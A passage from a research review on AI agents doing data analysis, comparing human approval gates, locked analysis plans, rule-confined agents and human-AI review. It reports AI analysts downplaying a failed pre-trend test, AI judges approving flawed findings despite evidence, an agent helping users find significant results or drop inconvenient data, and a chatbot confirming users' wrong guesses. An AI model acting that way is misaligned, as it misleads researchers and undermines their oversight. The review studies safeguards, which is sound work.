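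This is the arrangement in which an AI proposes and a human approves, except that the AI doesn't write the analysis code. In the comparison system, the same model wrote its own code and worked without human approval. The prompts were the same for the reasoning tasks that both systems performed.

Each system completed 25 runs on each of four datasets, for 200 runs in all. The datasets were the UK Biobank, a health and nutrition survey of Chinese households, a survey of Chinese adults aged 45 and over, and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three expert reviewers judged every run on three criteria, with the majority deciding.

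| | HLER | No gates, AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The identification strategy was credible | 65% | 31% |
| The text and results were consistent | 78% | 29% |
| The run counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

### Runs that stopped at a gate

In the HLER column, only 16% of runs counted as failures, even though 35% had a serious flaw, the lack of a credible identification strategy. The failure rate is lower because Zhu and colleagues recorded a successful containment, rather than a failure, when the person at the gate noticed a flaw and refused to approve the paper. In the other system nobody could refuse, so every flawed run counted as a failure.

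That rule makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers from being published. It doesn't show how much the work improved, since a gatekeeper who rejected everything would bring the failure rate to zero. Counting flawed runs the same way for both systems gives at least 35% for HLER against 72% for the comparison, so flawed runs fell by about half at best, rather than by more than three-quarters. The 35% is a minimum because the runs with unanswerable questions or inconsistent text may not all be among those with weak identification strategies. At least 19 flawed HLER runs therefore weren't counted as failures. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many runs the gatekeeper stopped, or whether any of them were sound.

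The gate was useful in one of the stopped runs. The AI proposed testing whether a rural health-insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. That comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a fixed script showed that they weren't (*t* = −4). In early drafts, the AI played this down and suggested that restricting the sample might fix it. Later AI reviews treated the problem more seriously, and the person at the publication gate rejected the paper.

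Zhu and colleagues identify that person only as a "human PI" (principal investigator) and don't say whether one person staffed all the gates, which could have required up to 300 decisions in the main experiment. They didn't measure how long the PI spent on each decision or whether another researcher would have decided differently. They also mention "gate-specific approval agents" that ran only in HLER, which leaves some doubt about how much of the approving a person did. The results might be very different if a busy researcher gave approval without checking the work carefully.

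The scoring may also have been less blind than intended. The reviewers didn't know which system had produced each run, but an HLER record could end with a documented refusal to approve the paper, and the other system never produced one.

### Which part of the workflow helped

The two systems differed in both their gates and their code, so the main experiment can't show which one mattered. The types of failure give some clues. Reviewers assigned each failed run to its most serious problem:

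| Main problem | HLER, 100 runs | No gates, AI-written code, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references or facts | 3 | 21 |
| Text that didn't match the results | 3 | 18 |
| A question the data couldn't answer | 4 | 17 |
| A flawed identification strategy | 5 | 15 |
| Errors in data handling or code | 1 | 1 |

HLER had 56 fewer failures. Invented references or facts account for 18 of that difference, the largest share, but they have little to do with who chooses the method. Flawed identification strategies account for 10, and errors in data handling or code account for none. Zhu and colleagues take the bottom row as confirmation that fixed scripts are reliable, but by this count the AI-written code did just as well. The count could easily miss coding errors, though, because a run with both a coding error and an invented reference might be listed only under the reference, and the reviewers'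 criteria didn't require reading the code line by line.

Zhu and colleagues then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes features one at a time to see what each contributes. It used 80 new runs on the two Chinese surveys, with 20 runs in each cell. The figures are failure rates:

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Removing the gates raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points, removing the fixed scripts raised it by 25, and removing both raised it by 50. Since 50 is more than 15 + 25, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two features may reinforce each other, although they call this exploratory. Their suggestion depends on adding the effects rather than multiplying them. Removing the gates multiplied the failure rate by 1.75, and removing the scripts multiplied it by 2.25. If these effects multiplied, removing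 both would have raised the failure rate to about 3.9 times its original level, which is more than the observed 3.5 times.

With only 20 runs per cell, the difference between 20% and 35% is 4 failures against 7, which could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.48). When the cells are combined, 11 of 40 runs failed with fixed scripts, compared with 23 of 40 without them (*p* ≈ 0.01), and 13 of 40 failed with human gates, compared with 21 of 40 without them (*p* ≈ 0.11). The evidence is stronger for the scripts than for the gates, even though the scoring rule favoured the gates.

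This is puzzling, because AI-written code was the main problem in only one run out of 100 in the main experiment. One possible explanation is that the fixed scripts also limited the AI's choice of method. A script can run only the kinds of analysis built into it, which rules out some unsuitable designs, and its standardized output is harder to misreport. Zhu and colleagues don't break down the ablation's failures by type, so this explanation is a guess.

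Some of HLER's benefit may be available without a gate. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier version in which the AI wrote the analysis plan and a person only selected the question and approved publication. When the AI had first received a description of the dataset's variables, missing values and distributions, 69 of the 79 questions it proposed were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 when it knew only the dataset's name and a broad topic. Both counts cover the AI's questions before any person had selected among them.

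Zhu and colleagues had also predicted that their safeguards would help most with data unlike anything in the model's training. The Qing registers had only 2 results in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and showed the largest difference in failure rates (16% against 88%). But the prediction doesn't fit the other three datasets. The survey of older adults had far fewer results than the UK Biobank (5,175 against 18,601), yet it showed the smallest difference (20% against 64%).

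### A locked plan with automatic checks

In HLER, a person decided what could go forward. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave that decision to a program. In its system for brain-imaging research, an AI writes a plan and software locks it before anyone computes results.

The AI turns a question into a structured plan. One plan tests whether people with dementia have a smaller hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, than healthy people. It names the two groups, the expected direction of the difference, the control variables, one dataset for the first test and another for the replication. It also states how many tests are planned and what counts as a pass. Software then calculates a hash of the plan, a fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the file. Fixed scripts run the analysis, and the AI drafts a summary. A program removes any number in the draft that doesn't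 match the record.

Five automatic checks decide whether the system may report the finding:

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | The result stays significant after a correction for every test |
| Measured confounds | The model includes any difference in site, scanner, magnetic field strength or software that is linked to the groups |
| Statistical power | The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
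| Stability | At least 60% of a fixed set of alternative analyses agree (24 for a single brain measure) |
| Replication | Each replication dataset shows a significant effect (*p* < 0.05) in the predicted direction |

For a single brain measure, the first check requires *p* ≤ 0.05/*M*, where *M* is the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests in the agent's log and the tests the scripts ran. If an agent declares one test but its log contains twenty, the result needs a *p*-value of 0.0025 or less. As long as the log is complete, the agent can't loosen the threshold by declaring fewer tests than it ran.

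Wei and colleagues offer three standards. Screen uses the first two checks, Replicate adds the replication check, and Full requires all five. The researcher chooses a standard before seeing the results, which removes the weakness in the immigration experiments, where the assistant that wrote the conclusion also decided whether to apply its own decision rule.

To test the system, Wei and colleagues built NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims that each came with a frozen plan and its data. They designed 150 of these as controls, each with a flaw that should stop anyone from reporting it. In 42 of the controls, the groups came from different scanning sites in unequal proportions. Another 42 were results picked from many tests, 42 used randomly shuffled diagnoses, 21 had too few participants and 3 failed to replicate.

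The study compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report: a fixed rule adapted from an earlier system, VERITAS; a panel of three AI critics adapted from another, NeuroClaw; a single AI judge; and a simple filter that accepted any result with *p* < 0.05 in the expected direction in every dataset. Besides the controls, the comparison used 46 claims about single brain measures, of which published research supported 31 and did not support 15.

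| Method | Flawed controls accepted | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| Panel of AI critics | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| Single AI judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Significance filter | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

CONFIRM has a very large advantage on the controls but almost none on the claims from the literature. Full and the panel of AI critics each accepted 15 of the supported claims, the simple significance filter accepted 16, and all three accepted the same number of unsupported claims. Full did somewhat better on a larger set that also included patterns across many brain regions. Both it and the single AI judge accepted 41% of the supported claims in that set, but Full accepted only 2 of the 19 unsupported claims, while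 the judge accepted 4.

### What the controls can show

Nearly all of the difference on the controls comes from the scanning-site flaw. The panel of AI critics accepted about 34 of the 150 controls, and 33 had that flaw. Among the 108 controls without it, the panel, the single judge and the significance filter each accepted one or two. Removing the confound check from Full raised the share of controls it accepted by 24 percentage points, while removing any other check raised it by at most 2 points.

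The confound check tests for the same omission that Wei and colleagues built into those controls. If the groups differ by scanning site and the plan leaves site out of the model, the plan fails. A score of 0% therefore shows that the check works as designed, but it doesn't show that CONFIRM would catch a flaw nobody had anticipated. For example, the check covers only site, scanner, field strength and software, so it would miss the problem if most of the patients took a medicine that shrinks the brain region and the healthy group didn't.

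The AI judges' results are more surprising, because the judges had received figures showing that scanning site was linked to the groups and still accepted at least 79% of the findings with that flaw. An assistant can approve a result despite having evidence of a problem. This is a good reason to put known requirements into code, since a programmed rule will always flag a problem it was written to detect.

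The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of freezing the plan. Every method judged the same claims using the same frozen plans and evidence, so freezing can't explain why one did better than another. Measuring the benefit would require a version of the system in which the AI could change the plan after seeing the results. The next-model protocol from Thomas and colleagues comes closer to testing freezing alone, and it blocked about three-quarters of the hacks, but it applied to models that label data rather than agents that analyse it.

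The controls also came with their plans already written, so they didn't test how well an AI chooses a method. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) offers some evidence on that by comparing analysis plans from the basic Gemini model with plans from a specialised data-science agent, which plans before it writes code. Across 99 questions, the basic model's plans scored 54% on average and the agent's scored 76%. Most of the gain came from checking whether the necessary data were available. The separate planning step made the plans more complete but didn't improve the choice of statistical tests, on which the basic model scored 81% and the agent 80%.

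### The findings that CONFIRM withheld

Strict checks also block findings that may be true. On the larger set, Full withheld 59% of the 51 claims that the literature supported. Of those withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset, and most also failed the stability check or the check on the number of tests.

Wei and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the published effects don't hold in these datasets under a plan fixed in advance. Some of the published findings may indeed be false. But true effects fail to replicate too. A study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five, and if a claim had to succeed in two such datasets, it would miss 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). The labels can't settle the matter, because they record what published studies report. (Two AI models assessed the articles, a third arbitrated and human experts finalised the labels.)

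A better test is whether CONFIRM's verdicts predict what happens in new data. Running by itself, CONFIRM produced 289 plans, of which Full confirmed 74 and withheld 215. Wei and colleagues then tested most of these claims on data they had set aside. The replication check passed for 41 of 65 confirmed claims (63%) and 22 of 144 withheld ones (15%). Only 25% of the confirmed claims and 3% of the withheld ones passed all five checks again, mainly because many of the new tests had too little statistical power. The verdicts do help predict which findings will hold up. But nobody ran the other methods on the same new data, so it isn't known whether CONFIRM's verdicts predict better than a simple significance filter would.

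CONFIRM also lets the AI propose revised plans after a failure, but the original plan's verdict stands. A program rejects any revision that changes the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, or that drops a control variable. Every revision adds to the number of tests, so each new attempt must meet a stricter threshold. Revisions that pass are then tested on data that was not used in the search.

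In one case, the original claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. CONFIRM withheld this claim because the laboratory had processed the scans with four versions of a program, and the version used was linked to the participants' ages. The AI proposed controlling for the version. The revised analysis passed the checks and held up in the new data, whereas the original did not.

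Wei and colleagues also gave the AI ten rounds to revise the flawed controls so they would pass, with up to ten proposals per round. None of the 10,716 revised analyses passed. In the persona experiment by Miao and colleagues, by contrast, agents could try 100 specifications and report one without any penalty. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), takes a looser approach in which the agent searches for better forecasting methods while the system logs each attempt. The researchers then test the best ones on data held back from the search.

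### An agent confined to approved methods

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) built an agent that comes closer to the strictest arrangement. It analyses bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic medicine delivers the same amount of drug to the body as the original. Under the standard method, the generic passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts lies between 80% and 125%.

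The language model reads playbooks that specify the next command, and fixed tools do every calculation. A configuration file sets the method, the treatment of incomplete records and outliers, and the significance level. The model can follow the playbook to a verdict or hand the study to a person, but it cannot switch methods to avoid an unwelcome result.

This restriction allows a mathematical guarantee. If every route open to the model ends in a verdict computed by fixed code, the model's false-positive rate can't exceed that of a rule that declares a success whenever any of the routes would. If only one route can declare a success, the limit is the false-positive rate of that method, whichever model follows it. With more than one such route, the limit rises. Sun and colleagues give an example with two tests, each with a false-positive rate near 5%. An analyst who tries the second test whenever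 the first fails has a rate of 5.87%. Handing a study to a person can't raise the false-positive rate of the agent's own decisions.

The guarantee applies only if the agent stays on the approved routes. Sun and colleagues compared the agent's verdicts with those of the configured rule on simulated studies. The tools alone agreed with the rule in all 900 cases. The complete agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed in all 14 of its cases, most of them chosen because a small error would change the verdict. In one, the interval began at 79.985%, just below the limit. This is encouraging, but an agent that departs from the rule in as many as 19% of such cases could plausibly agree in all 14. For a single scenario, they ran the rule by itself on 500,000 simulated studies, because running the agent on them would cost around $750,000, at about $1.50 a session.

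In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues let an AI propose changes to the method between studies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the agent's developer and proposed ten changes in succession, such as a higher significance level or a new rule for outliers. The researchers repeated this 20 times. When every valid proposal took effect without a statistical check, all 20 runs at some point had a method with a false-positive rate above the 5% target, and the highest rate was 9.8%.

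The researchers then added a check before each change. Software froze the new version, ran it on newly simulated studies in which the two medicines were not equivalent, and estimated how often it wrongly declared them equivalent. The change took effect only if the upper confidence limit for that error rate was at most 4.52% in every scenario. The required confidence level rose with each proposal, which kept the chance of ever approving a bad version to 0.5%, however many the AI proposed. These two limits combine to give the 5% target: 0.0452 + (1 − 0.0452) × 0.005 ≈ 0.05. No run adopted a version above the target, and the highest false-positive rate was 4.5%. In a second experiment, on tests of new features for a shopping app, the highest false-positive rates were 18.3% without the check and 4.4% with it.

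The check made the agent more cautious. By the end, it recognised 55% of the truly equivalent medicines without human help, compared with 86% when every change took effect. Much of that difference came from keeping false positives under control, since an idealised developer that knew the true error rates reached only 67%.

The protection extends only to situations that resemble the simulations. When Sun and colleagues tested the approved versions on studies in which volunteers' responses affected whether they dropped out, the rate rose as high as 5.8%. Bioequivalence also suits this approach unusually well, because regulators have already settled much of the method and researchers can simulate studies with a known answer. The experiment doesn't show how many errors the playbooks prevented, because no version of the agent was free to choose a new method for each study.

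### A human plan carried out by an AI

No trial appears to have isolated the effect of having a human choose the method and an AI implement it. The eye-disease experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest, because the same agent worked both from its own plans and from a supplied one. But the experiment used one dataset and nine runs with each kind of plan, and the supplied plan corrected one error but did not prevent another.

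The stock-market study by Gao and Xiao gives an indirect indication of how much estimates would still differ if the choice were fixed. Among agents that made the same leading choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.11 percentage points a year for the quoted spread, but up to 3.26 points for the realised spread. However, these agents picked their own methods, so those that made the same choice may also have been alike in other ways, such as running on the same model.

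Gao and Xiao later built a system that assigns method choice and implementation to different AI agents. One agent lists the defensible ways to analyse a published paper's data. A second rejects the invalid ones and specifies how to judge statistical significance before any estimates exist. A third writes the code for the approved specifications, and a fourth reviews it.

Across ten papers, the reviews recorded five faults serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test. Another had let the real effect contaminate a placebo test, which should find no effect. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers. The agents made these mistakes although they had the method in writing, but the separate review caught them before any person had checked the work.

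A trial that isolated the effect of separating method from implementation would give one agent the same datasets under four conditions. The agent would work from a human's plan or its own, and the plan would be either frozen or open to revision after the results came in. Comparing human plans with AI plans would show how much errors depend on who chooses the method, and comparing frozen plans with open ones would show how much they depend on freezing the plan. The datasets would need known answers. Researchers would have to record errors of method, code and interpretation separately, and count runs that stopped early the same way in all four conditions.

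## What changes when human researchers work with the assistant?

In most of the experiments so far, the AI worked on the data alone. But separating method from implementation also depends on people, who have to write or approve the plan and notice if the code departs from it. The largest test of how well people notice such departures is a randomised trial by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science paper.

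The teams reran the original code to reproduce a few selected results, looked for coding errors, and proposed and ran up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under different choices. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the "AI-led" teams, people were not allowed to read the paper, the data or the code, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

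| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

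A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing the outcome variable.

The AI-led figures are out of date, because the trial ran from February to November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. Claude Code has since reproduced most published results correctly in the benchmark by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues. The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams may be less outdated, because it depends partly on how people behave when they have help.

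In focus groups held in April 2025, members of AI-assisted teams described giving ChatGPT small tasks, such as writing routine code and locating files, while keeping the conceptual decisions for themselves. They had arrived at something like the split between method and implementation without being told to. They also thought ChatGPT had made them faster, but the timings don't support this. (The 25 participants already knew the trial's main results, which may have coloured what they remembered.)

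### Why assisted teams found fewer major errors

A workflow that relies on people to check AI-written code has a problem if they miss major errors when they check code with AI. The evidence that they do is moderately strong. The difference in major errors found between human-only and AI-assisted teams had a *p*-value of 0.006 after adjustment for the teams' skills and other characteristics, and 0.049 without adjustment. Some human-only teams found far more errors than others, and those using the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group. Of the errors the organisers knew about in advance, AI-assisted teams missed about 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

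One possible explanation is over-reliance, which *AI Knows Best?* (2025) defines as making a wrong decision by following an incorrect AI suggestion. When checking code, this could mean accepting an assistant's assurance that the code is fine. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of software developers, an experienced developer gave up on a careful review after reading a confidently worded AI summary.

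The trial gives only mixed support for this explanation. Assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found fewer errors, the opposite of the pattern expected from over-reliance, although the difference was not statistically significant. Assisted teams also found as many errors in data preparation as human-only teams did. They mainly found fewer errors in the regressions, such as control variables that didn't match the article, and even that difference was uncertain (*p* = 0.072). Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less responsible for the result when an AI shared the work. Participants became co-authors regardless of how well their team did, so they had little to lose by stopping early.

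More worryingly, teams across all the groups missed an average of 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. The differences between the groups imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78%. Reading unfamiliar code for a few hours is therefore a weak safeguard, with or without AI. A researcher who has written a plan has one advantage, because they already know what the code should do, whereas these teams first saw their paper that morning. It still seems unwise to rely only on one person's reading of the code.

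Newer AI reviewers can help with that reading. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes agents finding code that ran without an error message but computed the wrong quantity, a problem human reviewers had not pointed out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked scientists to assess reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. One expert thought the human reviewers were very good and that AI surpassed them only in checking the code. But in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of different models identified only 56.7% of the errors the researcher had planted.

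So the trial is a reason to strengthen the checking. It provides little evidence about whether a person should choose the method, because the original authors had already chosen it and written the code.

### Checking one step at a time

Another way to make checking easier is to divide the analysis into steps. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) compared two interfaces that did this with an ordinary chatbot that wrote and ran all the code at once. The first interface showed the AI's assumptions about the data, then a plan, then the code, and the user could edit each before moving on. The second worked through a series of smaller goals, each with its own assumptions and code.

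Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each completed six tasks, two with each interface. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that the AI, GPT-4 Turbo, always failed without human help. For example, one task asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, but the data listed Nivea under several sub-brands, so a search for the exact name would miss some products.

Participants felt more in control with the step-by-step interfaces and found it easier to verify the work. Yet in 31 of the 108 attempts, they declared a task finished when it still contained an error, even though they knew that finding the AI's mistakes was their job. This happened 13 times with the chatbot, 10 times with the three-stage interface and 8 times with the interface with smaller goals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

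Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They built PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data, writes a formula or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user can read an explanation, ask a question or edit the step. Sixteen people used both PISTA and a version that did everything without pausing.

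With PISTA, people gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, making an average of 4.4 relevant points compared with 2.9 using the other version. They also completed 53% of the subtasks instead of 50%, and noticed 2.1 problems per session instead of 1.8. These differences are small for 16 people. Better understanding is still useful because a researcher has to be able to defend the analysis, but it didn't clearly lead to better results.

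Checking each step can also make people relax too early. A PISTA user said that thorough checking felt less necessary as they came to trust the agent more, and a participant in the 2024 study felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step. Checking less could sensibly save effort if all the possible errors are within individual steps, but it is risky if the error lies in how the steps fit together, as when two reasonable filters remove the same group of people from the sample.

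Using these interfaces to test a hypothesis can also lead to p-hacking. PISTA's most popular feature, used by 15 of the 16 participants, let them change a step, create a new branch of the analysis and compare the outcomes. This is convenient when a spreadsheet task has a correct answer, but in a study of the minimum wage, comparing branches and keeping the preferred one would be p-hacking by the researcher rather than the agent. *AdaLens* (2026) presents an interface with a similar risk, since an analyst can redirect a long-running agent as findings appear. Such tools suit exploration, but for a confirmatory test the researcher would need to hide the outcome while editing the steps.

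### Approving a plan

A researcher can avoid that problem by reviewing the whole plan before any results exist. This works only if people can recognise a bad plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an assistant running on GPT-3.5 for everyday tasks such as exchanging currency and setting alarms. Some could edit its plan, some could intervene while it carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither.

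The currency task required two transactions, but the AI's plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The plan therefore failed every time unless someone edited it. Between 80% and 89% of the participants who could not edit the plan said they trusted it to produce the correct result. A bad control variable is harder to spot than a missing transaction, although a statistician reviewing an analysis plan would know the subject better than these participants knew the agent's limits.

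Editing raised the currency plan's average quality slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5. But three of the six tasks came with a perfect plan, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. The strict format probably explains part of this decline, since users could damage a plan by breaking the rules for numbering and dividing steps. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, but the finding that letting people edit a plan doesn't guarantee a better one is more durable.

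Since then, a "plan mode" has become a standard feature of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) lists several data-analysis tools that let users review or edit a plan before the work continues. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues tested a plan mode for Microsoft Excel that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent first asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan. Each of the 24 participants also used a version that started work immediately, for comparison.

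The agent's questions were the most useful part. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and those answers contained 44% of everything they asked for. Only 14% of their requests came after they had seen the agent's work, compared with 41% when it started immediately. This timing matters much more for a hypothesis test than for a household budget, because a late request may be a reaction to the results. If an assistant asks "which ages count as teenagers?" before running anything, the researcher can make that choice before seeing the results.

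Reviewing the plan itself added less. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw, and the finished spreadsheets were similar with and without the plan mode. The tasks were personal, such as choosing a film or a holiday, so they had no right answers to measure errors against.

This plan mode would also need changes before it could produce a frozen plan. Kumar and colleagues limited plans to seven one-sentence steps and told the agent to leave out technical details, which often determine the estimate in research. Their use of separate agents for planning and execution would carry over well. When a single agent had instructions for both, it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning or the plan during execution. With two agents, the one executing the plan could mark steps as done but could not rewrite them.

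A person at an approval gate may do better if their job is to find reasons to refuse, as the principal investigator's was in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. None of these interface studies gave participants that role.

### Help with planning and help with code

A study presented in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, looked at what analysts want from an assistant by distinguishing planning help from execution help. Execution help was code for something the analyst had already decided to do. Planning help raised the decisions themselves, for example by suggesting a control for players' ages or a model designed for counts. The 13 participants analysed the football red-card data for about 75 minutes. They believed an AI was advising them, but a researcher in another room was choosing the suggestions, some written beforehand and some produced with ChatGPT. (Researchers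 call this a Wizard-of-Oz study.)

All 13 appreciated help with code, mainly because it saved them from looking things up. Help with planning took more effort to consider, but 12 said it often gave them ideas they had not thought of. One hadn't realised that the data contained two ratings of each player's skin tone, which an analyst has to combine or choose between. Nine said that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at another moment. Often they had been busy with something else when the suggestions appeared.

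This shows a drawback of limiting the AI to implementation, since an assistant that only writes code won't mention the second rating. A researcher could get such suggestions without giving up control by asking for them before settling the method, then using the assistant only for code. That would also avoid most of the interruptions.

The participants' reactions show why the suggestions need scrutiny. Eight liked suggestions that matched their existing ideas, and one was pleased that the assistant had reached the conclusion they had just typed. Another found a statistical suggestion very convincing but admitted not knowing enough to tell whether it was sound. All the participants had rated their own programming and statistics skills highly, so beginners might struggle more. The researchers studied analysts' preferences and did not measure whether the suggestions improved the analyses.

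In that study, ChatGPT needed a researcher to guide it. Current agents can write a full plan themselves, so the difficulty now is mostly in judging suggestions rather than getting them.

### Talking to the assistant before writing the plan

Real users often hope for a particular result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that people testing product changes sometimes asked an agent to find a significant result or justify dropping an inconvenient day of data, and that the agent sometimes helped. A frozen plan would prevent this once the study was under way, but a conversation with the agent before the researcher writes the plan could still shape it.

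*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* examines how a conversation can mislead someone even if every fact in it is true. Its authors, the psychologists Batista and Griffiths, consider a person who has seen some evidence, *d*₀, and proposes an explanation, *h*\*. A fair source picks the next piece of evidence, *d*₁, from what the world actually produces, so the person's beliefs gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic source picks evidence that *h*\* would predict. If the person assumes that the source is fair, they update their belief in each possible explanation *h* in the usual way:

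*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

When the source chooses evidence based on a person's own guess, the average updated belief across all possible guesses and the resulting evidence is still *p*(*h* | *d*₀), so people as a group learn nothing. But each individual tends to become more confident in their own guess, because they keep seeing evidence that fits it. Even people who reason perfectly well can be misled if they don't know how the source chose the evidence.

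To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play a game with GPT-5.1. Each player saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, players stated their best guess and how confident they were in it. After each of the first two rounds, the AI gave them a new sequence. A player who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule.

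| How the AI chose the next sequence | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the player's guess. People became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. In a fifth group, the AI had instructions to praise the player's thinking but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of players found the rule. The examples a player sees therefore seem to matter more than flattery.

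The difference between contradicting and confirming sequences could be chance (*p* = 0.14), but the difference between the random list and the ordinary chatbot is very unlikely to be (*p* < 0.001). In the random-list group, 16% of people left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, which may have affected the results somewhat. The game was also abstract and took about five minutes. A researcher planning a study has more knowledge and more time, but is probably also more attached to the hypothesis.

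The experiment didn't involve data analysis, but the same process could plausibly affect a plan. Suppose the minimum-wage researcher says they expect job losses and asks what to measure. The assistant might suggest teenagers, restaurant workers and the first year after the rise, which are all defensible choices but also places where losses are likely to appear. If it never mentions hours worked or older employees, the researcher may feel that the discussion has tested the plan when the assistant has only made suggestions that fit their expectation, and freezing the plan would then preserve the bias.

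In the game, twice as many people found the rule when they were shown sequences chosen without regard to their guess as when they were shown sequences chosen to contradict it. This suggests a better remedy than asking the assistant to argue against the hypothesis. The nearest equivalent for a researcher is to start a new conversation, describe the question and the variables without mentioning the expected answer, and ask for the range of defensible outcomes, samples and models.

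## What if the researcher chooses the wrong method?

Splitting the work protects the choice of method from the assistant's influence, but the researcher can still choose badly. An obedient assistant will then carry out the poor choice quickly and present it well. Human approval doesn't reliably prevent this, since a few analyses with flawed identification strategies got past the human gates in the HLER experiment.

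### The wrong test, run perfectly

Suppose the minimum-wage researcher has survey data on 200 teenagers in each of 40 counties, half of which raised the wage. About 30% of the teenagers have jobs. The researcher plans to compare employment among the 4,000 teenagers in counties that raised the wage with employment among the 4,000 in counties that didn't, using a standard test that treats each teenager as an independent observation.

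Teenagers in the same county aren't independent observations, because they depend on the same local employers, and one new hotel can move many of them into work at once. Statisticians call this clustering. Ignoring it understates the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per county and *ρ* measures how alike people in the same county are. Even if *ρ* is only 0.02, the factor is about 5, so the real standard error is 2.2 times the reported one. If the wage rise had no effect, the test would still give a significant result about 38% of the time.

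Here is how one result would look under the planned test and under a suitable one:

| | Test in the plan | Test that allows for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in teenage employment | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Standard error | 1.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −4.5 to −0.5 | −7.1 to 2.1 |
| *p*-value | 0.015 | 0.28 |
| Verdict, if support requires the whole interval to lie below zero | Supported | Unresolved |

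In a split workflow, if the researcher plans the wrong test, the assistant can code it correctly and the verdict can still be "supported". Checks on the implementation won't catch the mistake. A second programmer would get the same p-value, five repeat runs would agree, and the code would match the plan.

In an open workflow, the researcher asks only whether the wage rise cost teenagers jobs. The agent might well account for clustering, which is textbook practice, and report that the evidence is inconclusive. But after seeing the weak result, it could also try restaurant workers or another age group and report a significant effect there. The open workflow may remove the researcher's error but bring back the searching and selecting that a frozen plan prevents.

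If a frozen plan is wrong, the mistake is at least in writing. A reader who knows about clustering can spot it and rerun the analysis properly, whereas a search across populations may leave no trace in the final report.

It would be even better if the assistant objected before the researcher froze the plan. Once the researcher has seen a p-value of 0.015, they have an incentive to decide that clustering isn't a concern in their data.

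### Whether assistants object to bad requests

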